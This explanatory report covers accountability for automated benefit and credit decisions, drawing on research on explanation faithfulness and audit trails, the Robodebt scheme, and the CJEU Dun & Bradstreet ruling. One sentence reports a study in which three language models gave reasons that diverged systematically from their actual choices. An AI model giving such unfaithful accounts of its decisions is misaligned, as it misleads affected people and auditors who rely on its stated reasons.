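# Delegating economic decisions to AI systems: explanations, audit trails and accountability

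## Explanations, records and responsibility: the basic ideas

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to produce information that an official or employee uses to decide. Governments use it to award and stop benefits, banks to grant loans, and insurers to approve medical treatment. Decisions like these are allocations, which give, refuse or withdraw money, credit, a service or a contract. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat such a decision as a process that starts when an organisation commissions the system and runs through design and daily use to any later investigation. They take this wide view because problems often begin outside the software, in the purpose someone gave it or in a bad assumption.

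An invented case shows what is at stake. A city council sends Ms Marsh this letter:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit. Our rules ask for proof of two months' rent payments, and you sent proof of one. You have one month to ask us to look at this decision again.

Did the council really refuse her because of the missing proof? If she appeals, what could the council's records prove about how it reached the decision? And who is accountable for the decision: the officer who sent the letter, the council, or the company that sold it the software?

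### Three kinds of automated decision

How much Ms Marsh could find out depends partly on the software. The simplest kind applies a fixed rule that a person wrote. The program counts the proofs of rent and refuses the claim if there are fewer than two. Anyone who has the rule and her file can redo the decision by hand. They can also check the rule against the law, which matters because a program can apply its rule correctly to every claim even when the rule misstates the statute.

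To build a statistical score, developers give a program thousands of old claims with their outcomes, and the program works out which features went with, say, overpayment. It then scores each new claim, and the council picks a threshold above which it refuses. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a loan model as its running example. In one version, the model is a single line in which higher income and a better credit history lower the risk score and recent defaults raise it. Each factor has a visible weight, so a reader can see at once what counts and in which direction. A neural network doing the same job may have millions of weights, and an auditor can inspect them and still not learn why one applicant scored high, though feature attribution methods try to estimate how much each input raised or lowered the score. The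 human choices around the model are easier to examine: which old cases the developers used, what they told the program to predict, and where the council set the threshold.

All of this assumes that the auditor has access. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to an outside supplier and was protected as intellectual property.

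A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. The council would give it the claim file and an instruction, called a prompt, and get back a decision with written reasons. A person can inspect the prompt, the file, the model's version, the settings that control how varied its answers are, and all of the output, including any written reasoning that came before the answer. They can also change one fact and run the claim again, preferably several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The stated reasons are also output from the model, and researchers have to test by experiment whether they match what produced the decision.

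### A true reason that was not the cause

Suppose the council uses a statistical model to score claims for risk. Ms Marsh moved house three times last year, and mainly for that reason the model gave her claim a high risk score. The system then put it in a queue for refusal. An officer opened the file, looked for a ground on which the rules allow a refusal, noticed the missing proof of rent, and picked the matching paragraph from a menu. Other people who sent only one proof but had low scores got their benefit and a note asking for the second.

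Everything in the letter is true. Ms Marsh did not meet the rule it cites, and a tribunal might well uphold the refusal. She would probably find the letter convincing. But the council's stated reason fails a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input to see whether the decision changes. If she had sent both proofs, the officer would still have refused her, using another paragraph from the menu. If she had stayed at one address, she would have her benefit.

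The letter justifies the refusal without explaining it. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation describes what actually happened in the process, while a justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. A justification may even cite a norm that played no part in the system's design, as long as the outcome complies with it. They give the example of a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside one wealthy neighbourhood. The company can say that it hires nearby people to support the local economy, when it may really want to keep out poorer or ethnic-minority applicants.

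Ms Marsh needs both an explanation and a justification. Even with a candid explanation ("three addresses in a year put you over our threshold"), she would still need a justification to judge whether a council may refuse people for moving house.

Courts have long been wary of reasons given after a decision. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) describes the American rule, which the Supreme Court restated in 2020, that judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Such a rule would not help Ms Marsh much, because her council gave its ground when it made its decision.

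The computer science paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a related distinction between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation of an allocation therefore names all the factors that actually influenced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning, whereas a clumsy explanation would have made the judge cautious.

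People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve people's work. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and their results would improve, though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided. Deleting the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes gives better evidence.

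Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular use. They doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful one. In an allocation, an explanation can acceptably omit a factor that shifted the score slightly, but not the factor that caused the claim to fail.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that accountability rests on the account an actor offers, not on inner processes that nobody can observe. On this view, a language model's stated reasons are useful audit evidence even if they came after the fact, because they show which norms the model favours, and auditors can link those norms to its training data. That may be enough for someone studying a model's general habits, but it is little use to an applicant who wants to know what happened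 to her claim. In the paper's own experiments on three models, the reasons the models gave also diverged systematically from the actions they chose.

### What a record can prove

Ms Marsh will need the council's records to find out what part her addresses played. An audit trail is the stored record behind a decision. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, want it to be chronological, to show any later tampering, and to link technical facts to the people who approved them. For a single decision, the trail has four parts.

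| Part | In Ms Marsh's case | What it helps to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Her form, her one proof of rent, her three addresses | Whether the software worked from correct facts |
| Version | The model and threshold in force that day (for a language model, also the prompt and settings) | Which system to test, and who approved it |
| Output | Her score, and the queue it put her in | What the software recommended before the officer acted |
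| Human action | When the officer opened the file and what the officer entered or changed | Whether a person did more than confirm the result |

An auditor who has the first three parts can rerun the claim with two proofs of rent, then with one address, and see which change lowers the score. If the council updated its model in the spring and kept no record of the old one, the auditor would be testing a different system from the one that refused the claim. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank in this position. Its chatbot steered a customer to an unsuitable mortgage, and months later investigators need to know which model, prompt and settings were live at the time. In many real organisations, they write, such facts are scattered across configuration files and email threads.

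Cobbe and colleagues insist that the record show what actually happened, because daily practice drifts away from written procedure. The council's manual presumably tells officers to consider each claim on its merits, but they may not always do so. Cobbe and colleagues also warn against storing everything, because a reviewer with too much to sift through learns no more than one who has no records.

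A record can also be complete, consistent and false. Brandes constructed one that passes every mechanical check he devised and still misdescribes the decision. No check of the record alone can expose this, so someone has to compare it with outside evidence, such as a second record that the decider does not control. In Ms Marsh's case, the officer entered "missing proof" as the reason, and an audit trail that kept only that entry would add nothing to the letter except a time stamp. Brandes also allows that a true and usable record may describe a bad decision. Such a record is valuable because it lets a reviewer find the mistake.

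It therefore matters who writes each entry. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, note that a log cannot reveal an event nobody recorded, and that a logged approval does not show what the approver understood. The European Union's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically. This duty applies from December 2027 for uses that include public benefits and credit scoring. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify which records would settle which claim.

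### Who has to answer

Records contribute to accountability only once somebody with power reads them. Much of this literature borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional tribunal. Interest groups or the public sometimes act as forums too, though they often cannot impose penalties.

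Consequences can take forms other than fines, and a body other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, for example, but parliament can act on what they find. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Transparency is not enough for accountability for the same reason. Even if the council published its model in full, no particular body would have to examine it or be able to do anything about it.

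When Ms Marsh appeals, the tribunal is the forum and the council is the actor. The tribunal can demand answers, but if it sees only the letter, it will ask about proof of rent.

Inside the council, responsibility is harder to assign. One manager bought the system, developers let it use changes of address, another official set the threshold, and the officer sent the letter. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to handle it. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, so that it doesn't have to work out who did what. It can start with the person at the top and let superiors question their subordinates in turn. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation, which Bovens finds hard to square with ordinary ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens considers fairest but which requires good records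 of who did what. None of these approaches holds the software responsible. Nguyen and colleagues observe that an AI system lacks the legal personhood to be a real actor, and some critics argue that delegating to one leaves nobody responsible.

### From advice to full delegation

The officer's share of responsibility depends on how much of the decision the council has handed over to the software. At the lowest level of delegation, the software gives advice and the officer decides. At the next, the software's result stands unless the officer objects. At the third, the software decides each claim while staff monitor the overall figures, and at the highest, the letter goes out based on the score without human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls case-by-case control "in the loop" and supervision from above "over the loop". Case-by-case control is the strongest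 form but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows. With supervision from above, staff can handle many cases but notice harm to individuals late.

A system's official description may misstate where it falls on this range. In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 items of data about each person, and the group determined what help they could apply for. Officially the software was advisory, and clerks could reject its result. They did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that studies automated decisions. Mostly they had no time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In many areas clerks treated the result as final, while in others they treated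 it as one part of a broader assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied the same system in *How Context Matters* and found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how far staff could oversee it.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises a similar doubt about Avola, a tool listed in a public register of algorithms as mere support for caseworkers. Because Avola seems to just apply the law, caseworkers and their managers may take its results as neutral and stop questioning them. This is a prediction, while the Polish figure is based on what clerks did.

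*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether oversight is nominal. This is a sensible first check, but a clerk with excellent software should rarely overrule it, and frequent overruling can have bad causes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, includes a study in which judges followed a risk tool only 70% of the time. It also cites work on sentencing in which race, age and employment predicted departures from the algorithm's advice.

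A more informative measure is whether people step in when the software is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) presents mixed evidence on this. Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, while recent work in real institutions suggests that expert judgement can correct an algorithm. Organisations can make reviewers more likely to correct errors by having them form their own view before they see the recommendation, or by asking them for written reasons whether they agree or disagree with it.

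Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and an organisation cannot avoid the restriction by adding a token human reviewer. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), treats a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. A reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they should consider all the relevant data. The log will show that Ms Marsh's officer opened the file and chose a paragraph, but whether the officer made the decision depends on whether they could have taken her claim out of the refusal queue and paid it.

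## Australia's Robodebt: a simple formula that produced false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Many of the overpayments had never happened. The software calculated them by dividing a person's yearly pay into equal fortnightly amounts, which anyone could redo by hand. About 433,000 people received demands totalling at least A$1.763 billion, according to NSW Courts' *Federal Court Labels Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme a “Massive… Stuff-Up”*. Money magazine's *Court approves $1.7 billion settlement for robodebt victims* puts the number of people at 443,000 and reports that the government had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

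### From yearly pay to a debt

The Department of Human Services (the payments department) paid benefits, and it designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services (the policy department) was responsible for the rules on benefits.

The payments department had compared its files with tax records for years. Catherine Holmes, a former judge who led a royal commission into the scheme, describes the older procedure in her overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, the ones with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle things, required the employer to supply exact pay details. Robodebt cut out most of that work:

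1. The payments department obtained from the tax office the total that each employer had reported paying a person in a tax year.
2. Software compared this total with the earnings the person had declared while on benefits.
3. If the figures did not match, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
4. If the person did not reply, agreed with the employer's total or failed to explain the gap, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
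5. The software treated each equal share as real earnings. Wherever a share was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, it recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back, often with a 10% penalty.

The department could take the money out of the person's current benefits or tax refund, or send debt collectors.

Officers had previously needed evidence before claiming a debt, but under Robodebt the department claimed the debt unless the recipient produced evidence against it. Such evidence was hard to get because some of the pay was five years old, the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to make people use the website.

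Many people never replied. In trials in 2015 only about 40% made contact, and some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. Replying could be just as harmful. Holmes describes recipients who logged on and confirmed their yearly income total because it was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it.

### A debt without an overpayment

Suppose a cook is out of work from July to December. She claims benefits and truthfully reports earning nothing. In January she finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight until the Australian tax year ends in June. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software divides that by 26.

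| Each fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings she declared | A$0 | None needed, as she made no claim |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared earnings | A$1,000 | Nothing to compare |

The software wrongly counts A$13,000 of undeclared earnings in the first half of the year. The size of the false debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as earnings rise. In a simplified, invented example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On A$1,000 a fortnight she would lose A$450, so the software would calculate a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, or A$6,435 with the penalty. Averaging also understates her pay in the second half of the year by A$13,000, but this does not reduce the debt because she claimed nothing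 then.

If the employer had given the real dates of the cook's job, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers were allowed to give the whole tax year as the period of employment. The software also could not distinguish the cook from someone who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and declared zero for half of them, because their yearly totals and declarations would be the same.

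Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Under the same invented rule, a person on benefits all year who earns A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$50 each time, or A$650 in total. Their average is A$100 a fortnight, so the software would deduct nothing. But when officials tested averaging on past records in late 2014, they noted that it raised debts by 13.06% overall, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into six people involved in the scheme.

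People who claim benefits often have uneven earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a professor who studied averaging for the royal commission, singles out students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

The department could have sent the cook a complete explanation in a few lines:

> Your employer reported A$26,000 for the year. We divided this by 26 and assumed that you earned A$1,000 every fortnight. You declared no earnings in 13 fortnights, so we want you to repay the benefit you would not have received if you had earned A$1,000 in each of them.

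This explanation is faithful. It includes everything that affected the decision, and it passes a counterfactual test, because if the employer's total had been A$2,600, the average would have been A$100 and the formula would have produced no debt. But the cook owes nothing, and the decision is also unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. That rule is meant to help people when they need it, and the cook needed help from July to December.

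No law let the department treat an average as income, so it could not justify the debt. The penalty needed its own justification because it implied that the recipient had failed to report earnings. Holmes found no evidence that anyone had thought about the grounds for charging it.

The software did not always follow the formula. It sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, and when it failed to match an employer's name, it could count the same pay twice. For those debts, even the letter above would have misstated how the department calculated the amount.

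### The government's case for the scheme

The payments department had far more mismatches than its staff could check. Tax office data for the 2013–14 tax year flagged about 260,000 people, but an official wrote in November 2014 that the department could review about 30,000 of the riskiest cases that year. Another 866,857 unreviewed mismatches had built up from the previous three years. Officials also argued that a digital process would spare recipients and employers paperwork.

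The Liberal-National government, elected in 2013, had made cutting debt a priority. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government expected the 2015 budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

Recovering money that people owe is a legitimate aim, but the estimate rested on weak assumptions. Holmes points out that a mismatch does not prove an overpayment, and that officers had probably already found most of the money in the roughly 20,000 files they reviewed each year. She also heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny.

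The scheme's designers also had a legal argument, which was that officers had long used averaging as a last resort when they could not find proper pay records. Two of the officials who developed Robodebt, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, saw no difference in principle between that practice and the new scheme, and both the royal commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that the two men honestly believed this. But Robodebt's software averaged a person's pay when nobody had searched for the records, whereas under the old procedure an officer searched first and the recipient often agreed that the average was about right.

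### The legal warnings

In October 2014 the payments department described the idea to the policy department. One policy official later testified that she had found the idea laughable, and another that it had made him want to swear, but neither told the payments department.

They did ask for advice, and on 7 November David Mason, a policy official, replied that averaging was not consistent with the law, that the debts could be wrong, and that he could not see how anyone would defend them in court. He wrote that the department could not let such a debt reach a tribunal and would have to investigate fully whenever somebody asked for a review. On 18 December an in-house lawyer added a single sentence of formal advice, which said that debts calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", but nobody passed this on before Christmas.

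Meanwhile, the payments department had drafted its own proposal. An attached checklist recorded that someone had assessed the legal risk and that no new law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that any of the department's lawyers had seen it.

The warning reached ministers in February 2015, when officials sent Morrison and Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, a memo that included the policy department's view that the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison signed the memo on 20 February and told the two departments to work on that change together. A week later Mark Withnell, a senior manager in the payments department, falsely told two policy officials that the revised scheme would not use averaging. He deleted the references to averaging from the draft Cabinet proposal and added a statement that the scheme would not change how the department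 assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The final version did not mention averaging, and its checklist recorded that no legislation was required.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that by then the two officials had realised the scheme did use averaging, and that the payments department had persuaded them it was lawful. The Department of Finance must also have understood that the scheme used averaging, since there would have been no savings without it. Holmes takes the harsher view that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed the scheme no longer needed a change in the law.

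### Would publishing the formula have stopped it?

One could argue that secrecy was the real problem, and that a clear public account of the formula would have ended the scheme much earlier. This argument has some merit. Mason needed only a week to find the flaw. Whiteford, who warned about averaging in 2017, recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought the government "can't possibly have done that". An explanation would also have helped individuals. If the cook had known what would happen to her A$26,000, she would have entered the dates of her job instead of just confirming the total.

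But the scheme continued for almost three years after the formula became public. By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The payments department paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the department restarted it.

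The Ombudsman had the formula but not the full legal history. The policy department sent him the 2014 advice and a more favourable opinion from 2017, and told him the scheme had changed since the 2014 advice. The royal commission found that this explanation was false, that the new opinion was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure. Officials had also withheld the original request for the 2014 advice. Without it, the Ombudsman could not see that the lawyer had been asked about essentially the same scheme.

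Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, but Holmes lists the tribunal and the Ombudsman among the checks that failed to hinder the scheme. A person could win an appeal without changing anything for others with the same kind of debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance benefit decisions with significant legal conclusions, and that officials tell department heads about important rulings.

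In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. That November the government accepted Federal Court orders that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone. It later cancelled the remaining debts and promised refunds.

Giving Cabinet both the formula and the policy department's legal advice in March 2015 would probably have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks that competent independent advice at that point would very likely have prevented approval without a change in the law. That change would have rewritten, years later, the terms on which people had received their benefits, and Holmes expects that parliament and the public would have resisted it.

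### Settlements, and findings against individuals

In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement between the government and recipients who had sued as a group. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, in place of interest on the money it had taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Press figures of A$1.7 billion or more also included refunds and cancelled debts. The court declared debts based solely on averaged tax data invalid, with some exceptions, according to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The government did not admit liability.

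In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that he had seen little evidence that they knew it was unlawful.

More evidence emerged after a new Labor government set up the royal commission in 2022. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the recipients went back to court claiming misfeasance in public office, which is when officials knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a new settlement that replaced the old one, so no trial decided the misfeasance claim. In September parliament passed a law exempting the payments from certain rules, according to OPAX's *Knox Class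 Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

The royal commission had also referred six people, in a sealed chapter, to the anti-corruption commission, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent former judge reconsidered the matter and recommended an investigation, the results of which came out in March 2026.

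| Person and post at the time | Royal commission's allegation | Anti-corruption finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Withnell, senior manager, payments department | Knew that the Cabinet proposal left out averaging, and helped to write it | Serious corrupt conduct: he misled the policy department about averaging |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, policy department | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct: she intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
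| Catherine Halbert, official, policy department | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer, payments department | Held back advice in 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and overstated the case for it in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of the payments department | Took part in misleading Cabinet, and tried to keep the legal problem from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
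| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | May have known that the Cabinet proposal was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

One allegation against Campbell was that she had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a nearly finished report on the scheme. Investigators asked PwC for any record of this. The firm produced eight documents, none of which mentioned such an instruction.

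The two commissions disagree most sharply about Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022. In February he had signed a memo noting that the law had to change, and in March he took Cabinet a proposal stating that it did not. The royal commission thought he should have asked why. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who led the anti-corruption investigation, replied that departments often changed their positions while developing a proposal, and that ministers treated the final version as guaranteed by their department heads. This proposal was one of 51 in the social services budget submission alone, and the Cabinet committee worked mainly from summaries. Kilgour added that if Morrison had asked, his officials would probably have assured him that they now understood the scheme better.

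Her last point is conjecture, because a direct question from the minister might equally have forced the policy department to explain in writing why its 2014 advice no longer applied. Kilgour also had a narrower question to answer than the royal commission did. She had to decide whether Morrison had been dishonest, while the commission held that he had failed in a minister's duty to inform Cabinet properly. She accepted that ministers answer for their departments even when they are not personally at fault, but she blamed the two departments, especially the policy department, for failing to tell him that the law had to change.

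Kilgour found that the causes went well beyond the two people she judged corrupt. The staff who designed the scheme were profoundly ignorant of social security law and did not properly involve their own lawyers. Their timetable was unrealistic, and a deputy secretary put unreasonable pressure on them to meet it. Because so many people worked on the scheme, several could have stopped it, and each could cite someone else's assurance.

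The investigation will not lead to any prosecutions. The anti-corruption commission can compel witnesses to answer, but criminal courts cannot use key admissions it obtained, and the remaining evidence was too weak. An earlier disciplinary process ended in 2024 with fines and demotions. ACOSS (2026), the national council of welfare organisations, said the findings would be devastating for the scheme's victims. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the findings. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objected that Kilgour had heard all the witnesses in private, partly to protect their reputations, and then named them in her report.

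The government has reversed its position since 2015. In the March 2026 *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek called the scheme illegal, and Plibersek also called it immoral.

### The unfinished law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. People would have a clear way to ask for a review of a decision. Departments would say on their websites that they use automation, explain in plain language how it works, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also suggested a body with power to audit these systems. The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

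Progress on this part has been slow. The Australian Information Commissioner checked 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. None had published a policy on it. In July 2026, three years after the royal commission reported, the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

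Two bills would change the law in opposite directions. A government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make decisions that call for discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warns that those decisions would become harder to review. A bill from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, would generally prohibit automating such judgements and require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. It was before parliament in September, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Robodebt automated only arithmetic, so a ban on automating judgement would not necessarily have covered it. Chaney's bill would also prohibit unlawful automation, but Robodebt was already unlawful, and its officials believed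 or claimed it was lawful.

A dispute over home care for older people shows that little has changed. Since November 2025, human assessors have had to enter their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, software that sets each person's level of funding. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and got a lower level, and the assessors could not override the result. In October 2026 the Ombudsman, Ian Anderson, called the system unreasonable and unfair, and found no meaningful public explanation of how it turns the assessors' answers into a result, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. He also found that the department responsible had not carried out the royal commission's recommendations on transparency, and he wants the law to let assessors correct the software's mistakes.

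## A refused phone contract and the right to have a credit score explained

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy. The check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments. The woman, whom the courts call CK, wanted to know why she had been rated this way, and her dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In February 2025, the court ruled that the company had to explain how it had actually arrived at the result. A company may struggle to comply even if it wants to, because a credit score, unlike Robodebt's few-line formula, may combine dozens of facts in ways that even its developers find hard to describe.

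### What the company disclosed

CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision about them, and the authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. By then it had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting", according to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

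In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided that this was not enough for CK to understand how the company had predicted her behaviour. The decision was final, and the City Council of Vienna had to enforce it. But the council concluded that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, even though the company had sent CK nothing new since the ruling. CK then sued to have the decision enforced.

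The Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out what exactly the company should hand over, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band counts alike

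The expert also wanted the company to add a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these details.

CK had good reason to check the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her. It showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the profile used for the phone contract had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was contrary to the facts. The company may have calculated two results by different methods, but the CJEU left that question open. Either way, the score explained to CK would not have led anyone to refuse her.

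### When a score counts as the decision

The relevant GDPR rights apply to whoever takes a solely automated decision. Dun & Bradstreet could argue that it had only supplied a number and that the phone operator had refused CK.

The CJEU had already dealt with this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and had paused CK's case while it did so. In December 2023 it held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on a person's ability to pay, if the firm receiving the score draws strongly on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, treats CK's case as following on from that ruling.

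Without the SCHUFA ruling, neither company would have been much help to CK. The operator had only the score, and the agency that calculated it said it had decided nothing. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the agency, which can fulfil it, but only where the operator draws strongly on the score. If an employee of the operator had treated the score as one consideration among several and sometimes overruled it, the agency could argue that this condition was not met. The outcome would then depend on how staff used the score in practice. The same difficulty arose with Poland's supposedly advisory software for unemployed people.

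### An explanation of what the company actually did

In CK's case, the CJEU held that a person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of the person's data the company used. The company must provide it even if its calculations are complex.

The word "actually" matters most for CK. The court said that if the profile behind the refusal differed from the score she had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference and describe how it had produced the profile. In the terms used for Ms Marsh's letter, the court required a faithful explanation, so a justification or an account of some other calculation would not be enough.

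The court reasoned that people need this right because the GDPR lets them express their view on an automated decision and contest it, and they can hardly do either without knowing the reasons. The judges therefore did not want Dun & Bradstreet to simply send CK the algorithm or a detailed description of every step, since neither would be concise or intelligible. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

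That is much less than the expert had asked for. CK can still get the credit profile and, under a separate part of the GDPR, her own data to check that they are correct. But the CJEU did not say that she must receive enough information to recalculate her score, or other people's scores for comparison. If Dun & Bradstreet tells her that three more years at the same address would have changed the result, she has no obvious way to test that.

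The court's ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country may not decide this in advance. If a company believes that the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The authority or court may then let the applicant see all or part of it, as far as she needs it to defend her rights, but secrecy does not justify telling her nothing.

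A business has a fair interest in keeping its formula from competitors and applicants who might game it. Showing the formula to a judge protects that interest and lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the calculation. The judge will need technical help, as the Vienna court did, and records of the data and software version used at the time.

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK's case therefore went back to Vienna, more than five years after she had won a final decision on her €10 contract.

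### A second right in the AI Act

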